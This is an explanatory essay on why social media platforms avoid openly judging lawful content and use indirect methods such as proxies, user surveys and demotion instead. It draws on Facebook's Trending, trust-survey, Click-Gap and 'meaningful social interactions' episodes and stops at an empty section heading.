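# Why Social Media Companies Avoid Judging Content, and the Indirect Moderation That Results

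## Why platforms hesitate to call content good or bad

Users supply nearly all of the content on social media. People post far more on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok, X (formerly Twitter) and Reddit than any visitor could look through, so software on each service picks and orders a small selection for each visitor. Social media companies also delete posts. Most governments require them to remove certain material, such as images of child sexual abuse, and beyond that each company writes its own rules about what may stay.

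Much lawful content, such as misleading headlines, copied videos, insults and bitter partisan argument, causes trouble without breaking any rule. Saying openly that this content is worse or more harmful than other content is a value judgment, and the large companies have often gone out of their way to avoid making one about lawful posts. Instead, they try to reduce the unwanted content indirectly, for example by asking users to rate posts or by showing fewer people the posts that spread in a particular pattern. They avoid judging content partly because of how a feed works and partly because of what happens to companies that voice opinions about their users' posts.

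### How a feed ranks posts

Ranking is the automated ordering of posts in a feed or a list of recommendations. X's "For You" feed is the best documented example, because Twitter published much of the code in March 2023. No major platform had published its engagement formula before, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*

*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes how the software ranks posts. It first gathers about 1,500 candidate posts for a user, roughly half of them from accounts the user follows. A small model narrows the pool, and a larger neural network then estimates how likely the user is to reply to, repost, like or react against each remaining post. Each of these actions counts as engagement. The software multiplies each probability by a fixed weight, adds up the products and sorts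 the posts by the total. The 2023 weights included 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like.

As an invented example, suppose a user has a 20 percent chance of liking a photograph of a dog, a 2 percent chance of reposting it and a 1 percent chance of replying. For a quarrelsome political post, the chances are 4, 1 and 2 percent. Counting only these three actions, the photograph scores 0.10 + 0.02 + 0.135 = 0.255 and the political post scores 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.27 = 0.30, so the political post ranks higher. In August 2026 X published new weights, which lowered the weight of a reply from 13.5 to 5.0. If the other two weights are unchanged, the photograph now scores 0.17 and the political post 0.13, so the photograph ranks higher.

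Li and Gao divide this calculation into forecasting how users will react and deciding what each reaction is worth, which they call "a judgment made by the platform". Yet X did not have to comment on dogs or quarrels to change which one comes first.

Most large platforms rank content in the same basic way, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), written after a day-long workshop with participants representing seven platforms. Their full ranking formulas often contain hundreds of further terms.

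### Engagement as a route to retention

Companies want engagement mainly because it helps keep users coming back over the long run, which is usually measured by the number of daily active users. In *Ranking by Engagement*, former Facebook employee Tom Cunningham (2023) writes that company leaders would give up a good deal of engagement for more daily users. They give individual teams engagement targets mainly because engagement is easier to measure.

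Several experiments support the link between ranking by predicted engagement and how much people use a platform. In 2020 researchers switched some Facebook and Instagram users to a mostly chronological feed for three months, and those users spent on average 20 percent less time on Facebook and 10 percent less on Instagram. Twitter kept a group of users on a chronological feed from 2016 onwards, and they saw about 38 percent fewer posts a day. Cunningham and colleagues caution that the ranked feeds in these comparisons also filtered out poor content, so predicting engagement cannot explain the whole difference.

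The goals of getting clicks and retaining users sometimes conflict. In 2012 YouTube began ranking videos by watch time as well as clicks. Clicks fell at first, but retention later rose.

### Five attributes and a double bind

Cunningham's essay lists five attributes of a post that a company might want to know. The last two columns give his rough view of how each attribute varies with engagement and with retention. A plus means the attribute tends to rise with that measure, and a zero means he assumes no relation.

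| Attribute | Meaning | With engagement | With retention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engagement | The predicted chance that this user will click, comment, like or share | | + |
| Retention | The effect of seeing the post on whether this user keeps coming back, which a company can only infer from experiments | + | |
| Quality | How the post scores on some standard other than popularity, such as accuracy, originality or an honest headline | − | + |
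| Sensitivity | How likely the post is to offend or harm, as with nudity, abuse, hate speech or bitter partisan politics | + | 0 |
| User preference | The user's answer to a survey question, such as "do you want to see more of this?" | + | + |

The evidence that engagement and quality are negatively correlated comes largely from Facebook. In 2019 Jeff Allen found, in internal analyses that later leaked, that troll farms ran a substantial share of the site's top pages and groups, mainly by reposting content that had already drawn high engagement. After Facebook began publishing lists of its most-viewed posts and links in 2021, Allen checked them for the Integrity Institute and found that each quarter 60 to 80 percent failed at least one basic quality test, for example because the account was anonymous or the material was unoriginal. Cunningham warns that such correlations can mislead, because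 if the ranking already hides posts that are both dull and bad, the bad posts that remain visible will look unusually engaging even if quality and engagement are unrelated.

His explanation is that a click records a first impression. If an honest publisher picks the most clickable of its true headlines, and a dishonest one picks the most clickable headline anyone could invent, the most clickable headlines overall will be false more often than the average headline. Readers learn to be wary, but the pattern lasts because they cannot perfectly tell the two publishers apart. Ranking by engagement does little harm for jokes and pictures, because what they offer is mostly the first impression.

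Demoting low-quality posts, which means leaving them online but showing them to fewer people, often increases use of a platform in the long run, even if it reduces use at first. Facebook removed some of the quality terms from the ranking formula for a random group of users. After one month, these users saw about 0.4 percent more posts than other users and were more active on most measures. After two years, they were less active. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but by three months it had passed that of the comparison group.

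Cunningham describes a different pattern for sensitive content. It also draws engagement, but demoting it often reduces retention, and users often give fairly positive answers when companies ask about it. His evidence here is thinner, consisting of one academic study of toxic posts, whose results he doubts, and what he knows of internal experiments. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave a rather different account in 2018, writing that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules even when they say afterwards that they dislike them.

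Company leaders still want less sensitive content, partly on principle and partly because it causes them trouble, but judging it causes them trouble too. In the summary of his essay on the Integrity Institute's site, Cunningham says that platforms attract "negative attention when they make substantive judgments" about sensitivity, especially when politics is involved. He describes this as a double bind in which companies want both "a garden with no weeds" and "clean hands". As a result, the stated reason for a policy comes to differ from the real one.

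Cunningham's first example is sharing patterns. A company may demote posts that spread in a certain way because its staff know that the pattern is associated with misinformation or hate speech. The pattern is then a proxy, a measurable feature that the company acts on in place of the unwanted content it tends to accompany. He finds this odd as engineering, because the pattern would be more useful as one input to a classifier, a program that sorts posts into categories. The company could then demote posts the classifier identified as hate speech, but that would make the company a visible judge of hate speech, which it hoped to avoid.

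Companies can also avoid openly judging content through the wording of definitions and surveys. Google's Jigsaw unit defines a toxic comment as a rude one that is "likely to make people leave a discussion", which presents an objection to rudeness as a concern about retention. Staff who design surveys often try several questions and keep the one whose answers best match the company's internal measures of bad content. Cunningham says this is how Facebook came to ask the awkward question of whether a post is "good for the world".

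In their write-up of the workshop, Cunningham and colleagues agree that a company can look for "an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial intervention". Cunningham was the lead author of that write-up too, so the agreement is weaker evidence. A Facebook document from 2020 is better evidence, because it explained that the "good for the world" question was meant to support models for demoting posts.

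### When retention can justify a demotion

The appendix to Cunningham's essay contains a formula that helps to show when a company can defend a demotion by pointing to retention alone. Put each attribute on a standard scale, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and assume that the attributes follow a joint normal distribution. Let e be a post's predicted engagement, q its predicted quality and r its effect on retention. Write ρe for the covariance of engagement with retention, ρq for that of quality with retention, and γ for that of engagement with quality. The best estimate of r is then

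E[r|e,q] = ((ρe − γρq)e + (ρq − γρe)q) / (1 − γ²)

The coefficient on q is the weight a company would give to quality if it cared only about retention. Suppose, for illustration, that ρe = 0.3, ρq = 0 and γ = −0.2 (these values do not come from any platform). The denominator is then 1 − 0.04 = 0.96, so engagement gets a weight of 0.3/0.96 = 0.3125 and quality gets 0.06/0.96 = 0.0625.

Quality has a positive weight even though it has no covariance with retention. Better posts draw less engagement, which by itself would lower retention by 0.2 × 0.3125 = 0.0625. For the overall relation to be zero, quality must contribute +0.0625 of its own.

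Suppose two posts both have e = 1, but one is of average quality and the other is clickbait with q = −2. Their estimated effects on retention are 0.3125 and 0.1875, respectively, so the clickbait ranks level with an average-quality post whose engagement score is only 0.6. A manager can defend that demotion by citing retention, without expressing any opinion about clickbait.

If sensitivity replaces quality in the formula and has a covariance of 0.1 with retention and 0.2 with engagement, its weight is (0.1 − 0.2 × 0.3)/0.96, or about +0.042. A company that followed the formula would move sensitive posts slightly up the feed, so anyone who wants them lower needs another justification.

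With these values, however, the weight turns negative if the covariance between sensitivity and retention drops below 0.06. Cunningham's table lists that covariance as zero, which would give a weight of −0.0625 and mean that retention does justify the demotion. In his text, he infers a positive relation from experiments in which demoting sensitive content lowered retention. His argument depends on the positive figure, which may well differ between, say, nudity and partisan politics.

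### Why companies hold back

Politics is the most obvious reason for this reluctance. After critics attacked Facebook in 2016 for using human judgment to choose its "trending" topics, the company replaced many projects of that kind with automatic systems. By 2020, Cunningham writes, engineers on its News Feed were told to avoid words such as "trust", "quality" and "authority" and to speak only of user preferences. In *Content Moderation and the Formation of Online Communities*, Dwork, Hays and colleagues (2023) note that companies in the United States have wide latitude to decide what they host, because the First Amendment restrains the government and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields their choices from lawsuits, so American law does not explain the reluctance.

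Many engineers also object on principle. By Cunningham's account, they argue that clicks show what users want, and that it is paternalistic for a company to override clicks with its own idea of quality. X has gone far in this direction. X (2026) announced in the documentation for its ranking code that it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature" and most rules of thumb, so that a model learns relevance from each user's past behaviour. The same document lists negative weights for the predicted chance that a user will block, mute or report an author, and a separate filter for spam, violence and gore. X's engineers therefore still decide how much a report counts against a post and what the filter should catch.

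Recent research has weakened the inference that people want more of what they click on. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports on a study that measured the values of 715 X users with a questionnaire and scored the posts in their feeds on the same standard scale of 19 human values. Posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to reach the "For You" feed than posts that matched them, since people often respond to what angers them. This makes it harder to treat a reply as a request for more, but it does not refute the charge of paternalism, because people may describe themselves in a questionnaire as better than they are. A feed that follows clicks can also affect users' politics. According to Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026), turning on X's algorithmic feed appears to have shifted users towards more conservative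 opinions in an experiment with nearly 5,000 people.

A more practical difficulty is that quality scores are hard to check. An engineer who predicts a click soon learns whether the user clicked, but gets no such answer about whether a post was good. Retention could serve as a test, but it takes too long. Cunningham and colleagues explain that companies usually run an experiment for one or two weeks before they launch a change. Facebook users whose feed ranking lacked the full set of quality terms still looked more active after a month, so a team that trusted the short test would have dropped the penalties for clickbait. Surveys are of limited help because answers change with the wording, and users often rate misinformation as "informative".

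Users also disagree about what they want to see. Dwork and colleagues build a model in which each user accepts some range of content and leaves if too little of what they see falls inside it. In a forum of ten people who post equally often, eight might post mild remarks and want only those, while two post abuse and enjoy everything. If each of the eight dislikes an abusive post four times as much as they like a mild one, they stay only if at least 4/(1 + 4), or 80 percent, of the others' posts are mild. Seven of the other nine people post mild remarks, which is only 78 percent, so all eight leave. If the forum's owner judges the abuse unacceptable and removes the two who post it, the forum keeps eight members instead of two.

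When users disagree about what is acceptable, any common rule drives some of them away. Personalization can prevent this. If the software shows people the posts they dislike only half as often, the threshold in the example falls to two-thirds and all ten users stay, without the platform deciding what counts as abuse. Dwork and colleagues warn that personalization can also shrink a community, because it changes who joins and therefore what everyone else sees.

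### The pressure to act anyway

If these were the only considerations, companies could leave lawful content alone. But Cunningham writes that they are also under pressure from advertisers, app stores, regulators, politicians, journalists, investors and their own employees. Advertisers do not want their products to appear next to abuse. Apple and Google can refuse to carry an app in their stores. The European Union and Britain have both passed laws that cover recommendation systems.

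Their influence shows in platforms' budgets. Cunningham estimates that platforms often spend around 5 percent of total costs on content moderation, although the prevalence of sensitive content and its effect on retention are typically closer to 0.1 percent or less. He also thinks conscience matters, since many employees feel a duty not to spread harmful material.

### Other explanations, and the companies' own

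Cunningham's essay is one former insider's account. It combines leaked documents and published research with his own recollections, and most of its examples come from Facebook. He could not document motives at companies where he never worked, so other explanations are worth considering.

The most common explanation is profit. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech research centre at Columbia University, has published a version of this argument, in which companies tune their feeds for long sessions, engagement and frequent return visits because these measure the attention they sell to advertisers. Companies would then leave bad content alone because it makes them money. This explains their hesitation over sensitive content fairly well, although advertisers complicate the calculation, but it doesn't explain their hesitation over quality well. If demoting clickbait raises retention,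 a company that cares only about money should have done it early and proudly, yet Cunningham describes companies being slow to act for years.

The effect on a company of intervening also differs from one service to another. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), a field experiment, researchers re-ordered people's feeds with algorithms designed to be "prosocial". Users then spent less time on Facebook and Reddit but more on X, so a company's existing feed isn't necessarily the one that keeps people on the service longest.

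Scale is another possible reason. By one estimate, a person would need more than 17,000 years to watch everything on YouTube, and no staff of editors could assess it all. Scale explains why companies automate, but not why they would demote a sharing pattern when they could train a classifier to look for the unwanted content itself. It also explains less every year, as language models become able to read posts in bulk. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) found that X now uses its own model, Grok, to moderate, label and rank posts, and that the parts of the system that filter and rank posts are the hardest for outsiders to inspect.

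Companies may also hold back out of sincere respect for their users' speech, as some of their own staff say. In *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms*, Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues (2023) draw on their experience to dispute the profit explanation. Three of the four were Meta employees, and they published in Lawfare, which receives money from Meta but handled the article through its standard process. They write that Instagram aims to create value for users and tries to demote posts only in a "necessary and proportionate manner" to leave room for expression. They describe trade-offs between engagement, surveys, content analysis and human curators, each of which has its own failures. Human curators in particular would not end disputes about whom to believe, because those disputes are political.

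Part of their account counts against Cunningham's. Instagram publishes guidelines listing types of low-quality, objectionable or sensitive content that it tries not to recommend, however much engagement they attract. This is an open value judgment, though it applies only to recommendations. For posts from accounts a user already follows, the article's example is that Instagram demotes posts it predicts may break its rules.

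Elsewhere they reason much as Cunningham says companies do. They justify action against clickbait by citing surveys in which users call it worthless, and say that "users know best what they want to see". They also acknowledge that Instagram's success depends on advertisers choosing to run ads. Respect for speech may well explain why a company demotes a post it could delete, but it is less able to explain why a company would choose a survey question because it produces the answers the company wants.

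### The indirect methods

Companies have found six main ways to reduce unwanted content without pronouncing on it themselves, and they often combine them.

- Proxy: the company acts on a measurable feature that tends to accompany bad content, such as a sharing pattern.
- Survey: it asks a sample of users about particular posts, trains a model to predict everyone else's answers, and adds the predictions to the ranking.
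- Demotion: it leaves a post online and shows it to fewer people. If it does not tell the user, the practice is shadowbanning.
- Delegation: it hands the judgment to someone else, such as fact-checkers, users or the writers of an outside rating standard.
- Demonetization: it withdraws advertising income from a video or channel that stays online.
- User setting: it lets each person choose how much of a certain kind of content to see.

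In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook's ranking of political content also considered whether users were likely to say in a survey that a post was worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12 percent.

User settings let platforms leave the judgment to others, but few people change them. Most platforms at the 2024 workshop reported that only a few percent of their users did so, apart from choosing whom to follow. Meta once tested a control that hides the number of likes on a post. When users had to turn it on, 0.72 percent did. When Meta turned it on by default, 35 percent left it on, nearly fifty times as many.

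## Facebook's search for trusted news without choosing it, 2016–2020

Between 2016 and 2020 Facebook tried to show people more reliable news without saying which publishers were reliable. It started by dismissing the people who chose its news topics.

### The end of the Trending editors

Facebook introduced Trending in 2014 as a short list of news topics popular on the site. An algorithm gathered stories from users' posts, and contractors picked topics from them and wrote the descriptions. The contractors also relied on lists of news outlets. For example, they could give a topic a higher "importance level" if it was prominent among the ten outlets on one list.

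In May 2016 the technology site Gizmodo published an unnamed former contractor's claims that the editors had deliberately suppressed conservative news. John Thune, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, demanded an explanation. According to Fortune's *Facebook Says No Evidence of Political Bias In ‘Trending Topics’* (2016), he called any attempt by a neutral platform to manipulate political discussion "an abuse of trust". Zuckerberg invited more than a dozen conservative politicians and media figures to discuss the matter.

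Facebook's inquiry took about two weeks. In *Response to Chairman John Thune’s letter on Trending Topics*, the company's general counsel, Stretch (2016), reported that reviewers had approved conservative and liberal topics at "virtually identical rates". He found no systematic bias but could not exclude isolated cases. The approval rates show how reviewers treated the topics they saw, but are weaker evidence about which topics reached them. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Thune Statement on Facebook Response to Questions About “Trending Topics” Bias Allegations*, Facebook admitted that before July 2015 its guidance may sometimes have kept out popular topics because major news outlets had not covered them. Such a rule could disadvantage stories that circulated mainly on small conservative sites, even if every reviewer applied it fairly.

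Facebook stopped using the lists of outlets, and on 26 August it dismissed the team, which had 19 curators and 7 copy editors according to Quartz's *After replacing human editors with an algorithm*. Facebook's announcement, *Search FYI*, gave the need to cover more topics and countries as the main reason, but added that the change let its staff "make fewer individual decisions about topics". Some people stayed on to check that each topic concerned a real news event, so that #lunch would not trend every day at noon.

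Two days after the dismissals, Trending promoted a false story that Fox News had fired its presenter Megyn Kelly for supporting Hillary Clinton. The story had more than 200,000 likes, and Facebook did not take it off the list until the next morning. Fortune (2016) reported in October that The Washington Post had recorded what was trending every hour and found that fake stories kept getting through. Ingram (2016), in *Why Getting Rid of Human Editors Won’t Solve Facebook’s Bias Problem*, objected to the premise of the change, arguing that software that picks newsworthy topics also leaves others out, so the programmers are in effect editors.

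Facebook removed Trending in June 2018. *Removing Trending From Facebook* (Hardiman, 2018) described it as a minor product, available in five countries and responsible for less than 1.5 percent of clicks to news publishers. The dispute over Trending mattered far more than the feature itself, because Facebook afterward shut down many other projects that used human judgment.

### Two questions for users

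By January 2018 Facebook faced the opposite complaint, that it had let false news spread before the 2016 election. Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed would give priority to trustworthy sources. Facebook could decide for itself which sources to trust, he wrote, "but that's not something we're comfortable with". He rejected outside experts because, although they would take the decision out of Facebook's hands, they would probably not solve "the objectivity problem" (Chapman, 2018, *Facebook to let users rank 'trust' in news sources*). Zuckerberg therefore wanted a judge other than Facebook that people would find hard to accuse of bias, and he settled on Facebook's users.

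The reporter Alex Kantrowitz of BuzzFeed News published the whole survey. According to Kantrowitz, in *This Is Facebook's News Survey*, Facebook wrote it without outside help, and it had two questions:

1. "Do you recognize the following websites" (yes or no)
2. "How much do you trust each of these domains?" (entirely, a lot, somewhat, barely or not at all)

Mosseri (2018), the head of the News Feed, wrote in *Helping Ensure News on Facebook Is From Trusted Sources* that the company had surveyed a diverse and representative sample of American users. Poynter reported that he defended keeping the survey short by saying that complicated surveys can confuse people and bias the results.

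Facebook said it was looking for "broadly trusted" sources, and Zuckerberg said he wanted to favour those trusted beyond their own readers. But he also wrote that the company dropped the answers of anyone who did not know a source, so a source's score was the number of people who trusted it divided by the number who knew it. In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 people know a national broadcaster and 495 of them trust it, while 100 know a partisan website and 80 of them trust it. The broadcaster scores 0.55 and the website 0.80, so the ratio alone favours the website, which only its own readers trust.

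Mosseri addressed this problem on Twitter, where he said that a broadly trusted source was one trusted by people with a wide range of reading habits (Nieman Lab, 2018). Suppose 90 of the 100 people who know the partisan site read mostly partisan news, and 78 of them trust it, while only 2 of the other 10 do. Averaging the two groups gives (0.87 + 0.20)/2, or about 0.53. If the 900 people who know the broadcaster split evenly between the two groups, with 60 percent trust in one and 50 percent in the other, its score stays at 0.55, just above the partisan site's. Mosseri's announcement has no formula, so equal weighting is only one way Facebook might have combined the groups. Cunningham lists "broad trust" among the things Facebook calculated from metadata and describes it as the diversity of engagement across users, which suggests that the company used people's behavior on the site as well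 as their survey answers.

Mosseri said trust was a big ranking signal for publishers Facebook had data on and was not used for the rest. Trusted publishers could expect more distribution and distrusted ones less, though Zuckerberg said the total amount of news in the feed would stay the same. In May 2018 Zuckerberg told news executives that Facebook was already ranking publishers by trust and would "dial up the intensity" over time, according to Nieman Lab. In July and August the company extended the ranking to India, Britain, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Brazil.

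The News Media Alliance, a publishers' trade group, welcomed the idea of favouring trusted sources. The Intercept (2018) was scornful, writing that Facebook had replaced the biases of a team of experts with those of two billion people. Kantrowitz pointed out that these were the same users who had spread the false news.

### How well lay ratings work

The psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested that worry in *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality* (2019). They had 1,010 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 970 recruited through the survey firm Lucid rate 60 news sources, including mainstream outlets, "hyperpartisan" sites such as Breitbart and Daily Kos, and sites that published plainly false stories. They gave Democrats and Republicans equal weight.

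With one exception, every mainstream source scored higher than every hyperpartisan or fake one in both surveys. The balanced ratings also correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In one survey, hyperpartisan sites averaged 1.8 out of 5 among members of both parties, while mainstream outlets averaged 2.9 among Democrats and 2.3 among Republicans, according to MIT News' *Want to squelch fake news?*.

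The correlation is less impressive than it looks because it comes largely from the low marks that both groups gave to the worst sites. They disagreed much more about mainstream outlets, as Nieman Lab pointed out. There were also only eight fact-checkers. Ratings like these can help a company push down fabricated news, but they are a poor basis for ranking one newspaper above another, and Facebook's survey covered ordinary publishers too.

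Pennycook and Rand also found a fault in the rule Zuckerberg had described. The ratings became much less useful when they counted only people who knew the source, as Facebook did. About 15 percent of people knew the average hyperpartisan site and 9 percent the average fake one, and those who did tended to like it. According to Columbia Journalism Review, Republicans who knew the sites gave hyperpartisan sources an average trust score of 0.45 and mainstream ones 0.40. Among Democrats the figures were 0.38 and 0.57. If the parties are weighted equally, mainstream outlets lead by only 0.485 to 0.415. Facebook also considered reading habits, which may have corrected some of this, but the researchers couldn't examine that part of the system.

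People distrust nearly all the sources they have never heard of, so counting everyone's answers penalizes honest but unknown sites as well as fake ones.

Another risk is that people who know a survey will affect the feed may answer strategically. Epstein, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Will the crowd game the algorithm?*, distinguish between attackers, who might flood an open poll with fake accounts, and ordinary users, who might exaggerate their trust in sites on their own political side. A platform can largely prevent flooding by choosing whom to ask, as election pollsters do.

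To test the second possibility, the researchers asked 984 Americans Facebook's two questions about news sites. Each person rated 30 sites from a pool of 89, ten from each of three categories. Half of the participants first read a notice that the overall results would go to Facebook so that trusted sites could reach more people. The notice made no significant difference to how well people told the sites apart. Overall, mainstream sites scored about 0.74 points higher than the others on the five-point scale. For the 60 sites that fact-checkers had also rated, the correlation between participants' and fact-checkers' ratings was 0.868 without the notice and 0.877 with it. Republicans agreed with the fact-checkers less than Democrats did (correlations of 0.686 and 0.887 among those who read the notice), mainly because they trusted mainstream outlets less.

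The warning's one effect was to slightly widen the gap between the average ratings of Democrats and Republicans, as one would expect if some people were answering strategically. The two sides moved by similar amounts in opposite directions, so the changes cancelled out in the average. That depends on the parties having equal weight and being equally willing to game the survey. Epstein and colleagues concede that users might try harder if Facebook itself were asking. A publisher with a loyal audience could also urge its readers to give it top marks, which nobody had reason to do in an academic study.

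These experiments support a narrower claim than Zuckerberg's, that ordinary Americans can identify the worst news sites even when they know how their answers will be used. But the participants rated sites in a questionnaire, so the experiments do not show how Facebook's survey affected anyone's feed.

### Click-Gap

Surveys cannot cover most of the web. Only 30 percent of the answers in the study by Epstein and colleagues came from people who recognized the site in question, and Mosseri had already said that Facebook did not count trust where it lacked data. In 2019 the company began using Click-Gap, a signal that needs no survey. It compares the traffic a site gets from Facebook with the site's standing on the wider web. A site that does far better on Facebook than elsewhere may be succeeding because the feed favors clickbait.

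A newspaper and a content farm might each get a million clicks a month from Facebook, while the newspaper gets four million visits from elsewhere and the farm gets 50,000. The ratio of Facebook clicks to other visits is then 0.25 for the newspaper and 20 for the farm, so Facebook can demote the farm without anyone reading its articles. Cunningham counts Click-Gap among the metadata features that the company used to identify low-quality content, so it is a proxy in the sense used earlier.

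The signal leaves the judgment to everyone who links to sites or visits them directly. Like the survey, it favours publishers that are already well known. A new local news site whose readers all found it on Facebook would have the same lopsided ratio as the content farm. But the signal is harder to manipulate through partisan voting, since a publisher would have to build an audience outside Facebook.

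### A quality score behind the scenes

In the late 2010s Facebook also rated posts itself, using its Feed Unified Scoring System. Cunningham describes this as an internal quality score and cites a leaked analysis from 2019 in which low-quality posts had significantly higher predicted engagement. He could not tell whether the analysis covered all available posts or only those that users saw, so his warning about such correlations applies here too.

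Facebook gave publishers a separate score, "news ecosystem quality" (NEQ). Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, describe it as a secret ranking based on signals about the quality of a publisher's journalism. It usually played a minor part in the feed.

That changed after the November 2020 presidential election. Employees showed Zuckerberg that false claims about discarded ballots and miscounted votes were among the most popular news stories on the site, and proposed giving NEQ more weight. He agreed several days after the vote. CNN, The New York Times and NPR became much more visible, while strongly partisan pages such as Breitbart on the right and Occupy Democrats on the left became less visible. Facebook had prepared the change months earlier as one of its "break glass" measures for a contested election.

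Some employees asked whether the "nicer news feed" could stay. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of cleaning up the platform, said there had "never been a plan" to make the changes permanent. John Hegeman, who ran the News Feed, said the company might undo them but would learn from them.

The episode is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's position in 2018. Facebook had a view of which publishers did better journalism, precise enough to act on within days, but it kept that view secret and gave it little influence in normal times. NEQ ran all year at a low weight, and the emergency changed only how much it counted. This weakens the reply Facebook might give, that an emergency justifies a judgment it should not make every day and that a score built for emergencies might be unfair to some publishers if it ran all year.

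### The "bad for the world" experiment

In the same month, Facebook's engineers and data scientists posted the results of another survey on the company's internal network. They had asked users to rate posts they had seen as "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Users were more likely to call a post bad if it had reached many people, a finding that alarmed some employees.

The team trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and demoted those posts. Users then saw less objectionable content, but they also opened Facebook less often. The company calls each visit a session, and its executives watch the number of sessions closely. The internal summary said the results were good "except that it led to a decrease in sessions", which prompted the team to try a second version that demoted more posts, but each one less strongly. Facebook approved the second version,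 which left more objectionable posts in people's feeds than the first but did not reduce sessions or time spent.

A spokesman told the reporters that the company never made a change to the feed solely because of its effect on time spent. That may be true, but the internal summary gives the fall in sessions as the reason for weakening this change. When Facebook and YouTube demoted clickbait and tabloid-style videos, use fell or lagged at first and recovered later, so the early tests may have exaggerated the stronger version's long-term effect on use. But if people mostly called posts bad because they were abusive or bitterly partisan, Cunningham's account would predict a lasting decline.

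Political risk mattered as well as traffic. Facebook had built a tool to demote "hate bait", meaning posts that do not quite break the hate speech rules but provoke many hateful comments. Two people familiar with the discussions told Roose and colleagues that the company limited the tool to groups after its policy team found that using it on pages would mainly affect right-wing publishers. Rosen denied that politics was the reason. He said the tool could punish publishers for their followers' comments, and that opponents could hurt a page by filling it with abuse. Any rule that judges posts by the reactions to them has this second weakness.

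### The words engineers avoided

Cunningham, a former Facebook employee, recalls that the company told News Feed engineers in 2020 to avoid words such as "trust" and "quality". He cites no document for this, so it is weaker evidence than the leaked analyses he quotes elsewhere.

Some of the public record fits Cunningham's account. Mosseri's 2018 announcement was headed "Trusted Sources" and promised that the news people saw would be "high quality". The 2020 survey project used the vaguer idea of what users thought was good or bad for the world. But the score that Zuckerberg gave more weight that November still had "quality" in its name. If the instruction was as Cunningham remembers, it changed how engineers talked about their work more than what they measured.

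### Are surveys more legitimate than executives' choices?

Zuckerberg's argument for the survey has some force. If a few executives ranked newspapers, they would impose their own taste on two billion people, and users have an obvious claim to influence a feed that exists for them. The experiments also show that users' answers are informative, at least about the worst sites.

Yet Facebook made several decisions that users never saw. It wrote the questions, and it chose to ignore people who did not know a source. In Pennycook and Rand's data, that choice alone puts hyperpartisan sites above mainstream ones among Republicans. Another decision was how to weight the two parties. Pennycook and Rand weighted them equally, which is easier to defend politically, but a nationally representative weighting would have favoured Democrats slightly and matched the fact-checkers a little better. No survey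 can settle whether political defensibility or accuracy matters more. Facebook also decided how strongly trust should affect the ranking, and said it would increase the effect over time.

The "bad for the world" experiment is a better test, because the users' answers conflicted with what the company wanted. If Facebook had treated those answers as authoritative, it would have had to accept the loss of sessions or explain publicly why it would not. The weaker version could be defended on the grounds that people who open an app less often are also expressing a preference, but that left Facebook's executives to decide whether answers or visits were the better guide to what users want.

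One advantage of having executives choose trusted sources is that they can be asked to justify their choices. A publisher that loses traffic because of a survey learns only that people distrust it. Mike Caulfield, who ran a project on digital polarization, suggested at the time that Facebook instead rate sources on specific qualities, such as whether they label news, opinion and analysis correctly. He thought this would be far more objective than asking people whom they trust, and publishers would also learn what to fix. But Facebook would have had to say which qualities matter, and after the fight over Trending it had reason to expect that doing so would bring another letter from the Senate.

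Facebook could have partly answered these objections by publishing the survey scores and the formula. Publishers could then have checked both, but Facebook would also have been publicly endorsing a ranking of newspapers.

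## Facebook's limits on political content, 2018–2025

In January 2018, the month he announced the trust survey, Zuckerberg also gave the News Feed's managers a new goal. Posts would now rank higher if they prompted "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) between friends and relatives. The new ranking turned out to favor angry political posts, and Facebook spent years looking for ways to show fewer of them without judging each one.

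### Points for meaningful interaction

Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice, saying he expected users to spend less time on the site but citing research that watching videos passively was worse for people than talking to one another. The company also had a commercial reason. Hagey and Horwitz, drawing on leaked internal documents, report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that likes, comments and reshares had fallen through 2017, and that staff feared users might eventually leave.

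Facebook took little more than a month to decide how much a comment was worth compared with a like. Staff surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which responses they found meaningful, and combined the answers with internal experiments. According to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a like earned 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text earned 5, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30. A comment was significant if it had about five or more different words. Facebook could then multiply the total by 0.5 if the people involved were connected only by belonging to the same group, and by 0.3 if they were strangers.

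In an invented example, a holiday photograph with 40 likes from friends scores 40, if interactions between friends count in full. A political post with ten angry reactions and five long comments scores 50 + 150 = 200 if they all come from friends, and 200 × 0.3 = 60 if they all come from strangers, which is still more than the photograph. A comment offering condolences earns the same points as an insult of the same length. Many people in the survey cared little about whether their posts were reshared, yet a reshare with a few words added earned the maximum.

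In tests that August, time on the site had fallen, as Zuckerberg predicted, but the decline in comments had slowed and the number of daily users had mostly improved. Between the second half of 2017 and the first half of 2018, traffic to publishers fell, by 13 percent at BuzzFeed, 12 percent at ABC News and 46 percent at Breitbart. The formula made no mention of politics, but Facebook still faced charges of bias. Republican leaders complained to the company in June 2018, and Brad Parscale, who ran Donald Trump's digital campaign in 2016, later said that talk of a "healthy" feed was a cover for showing less conservative video.

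### What spread through reshares

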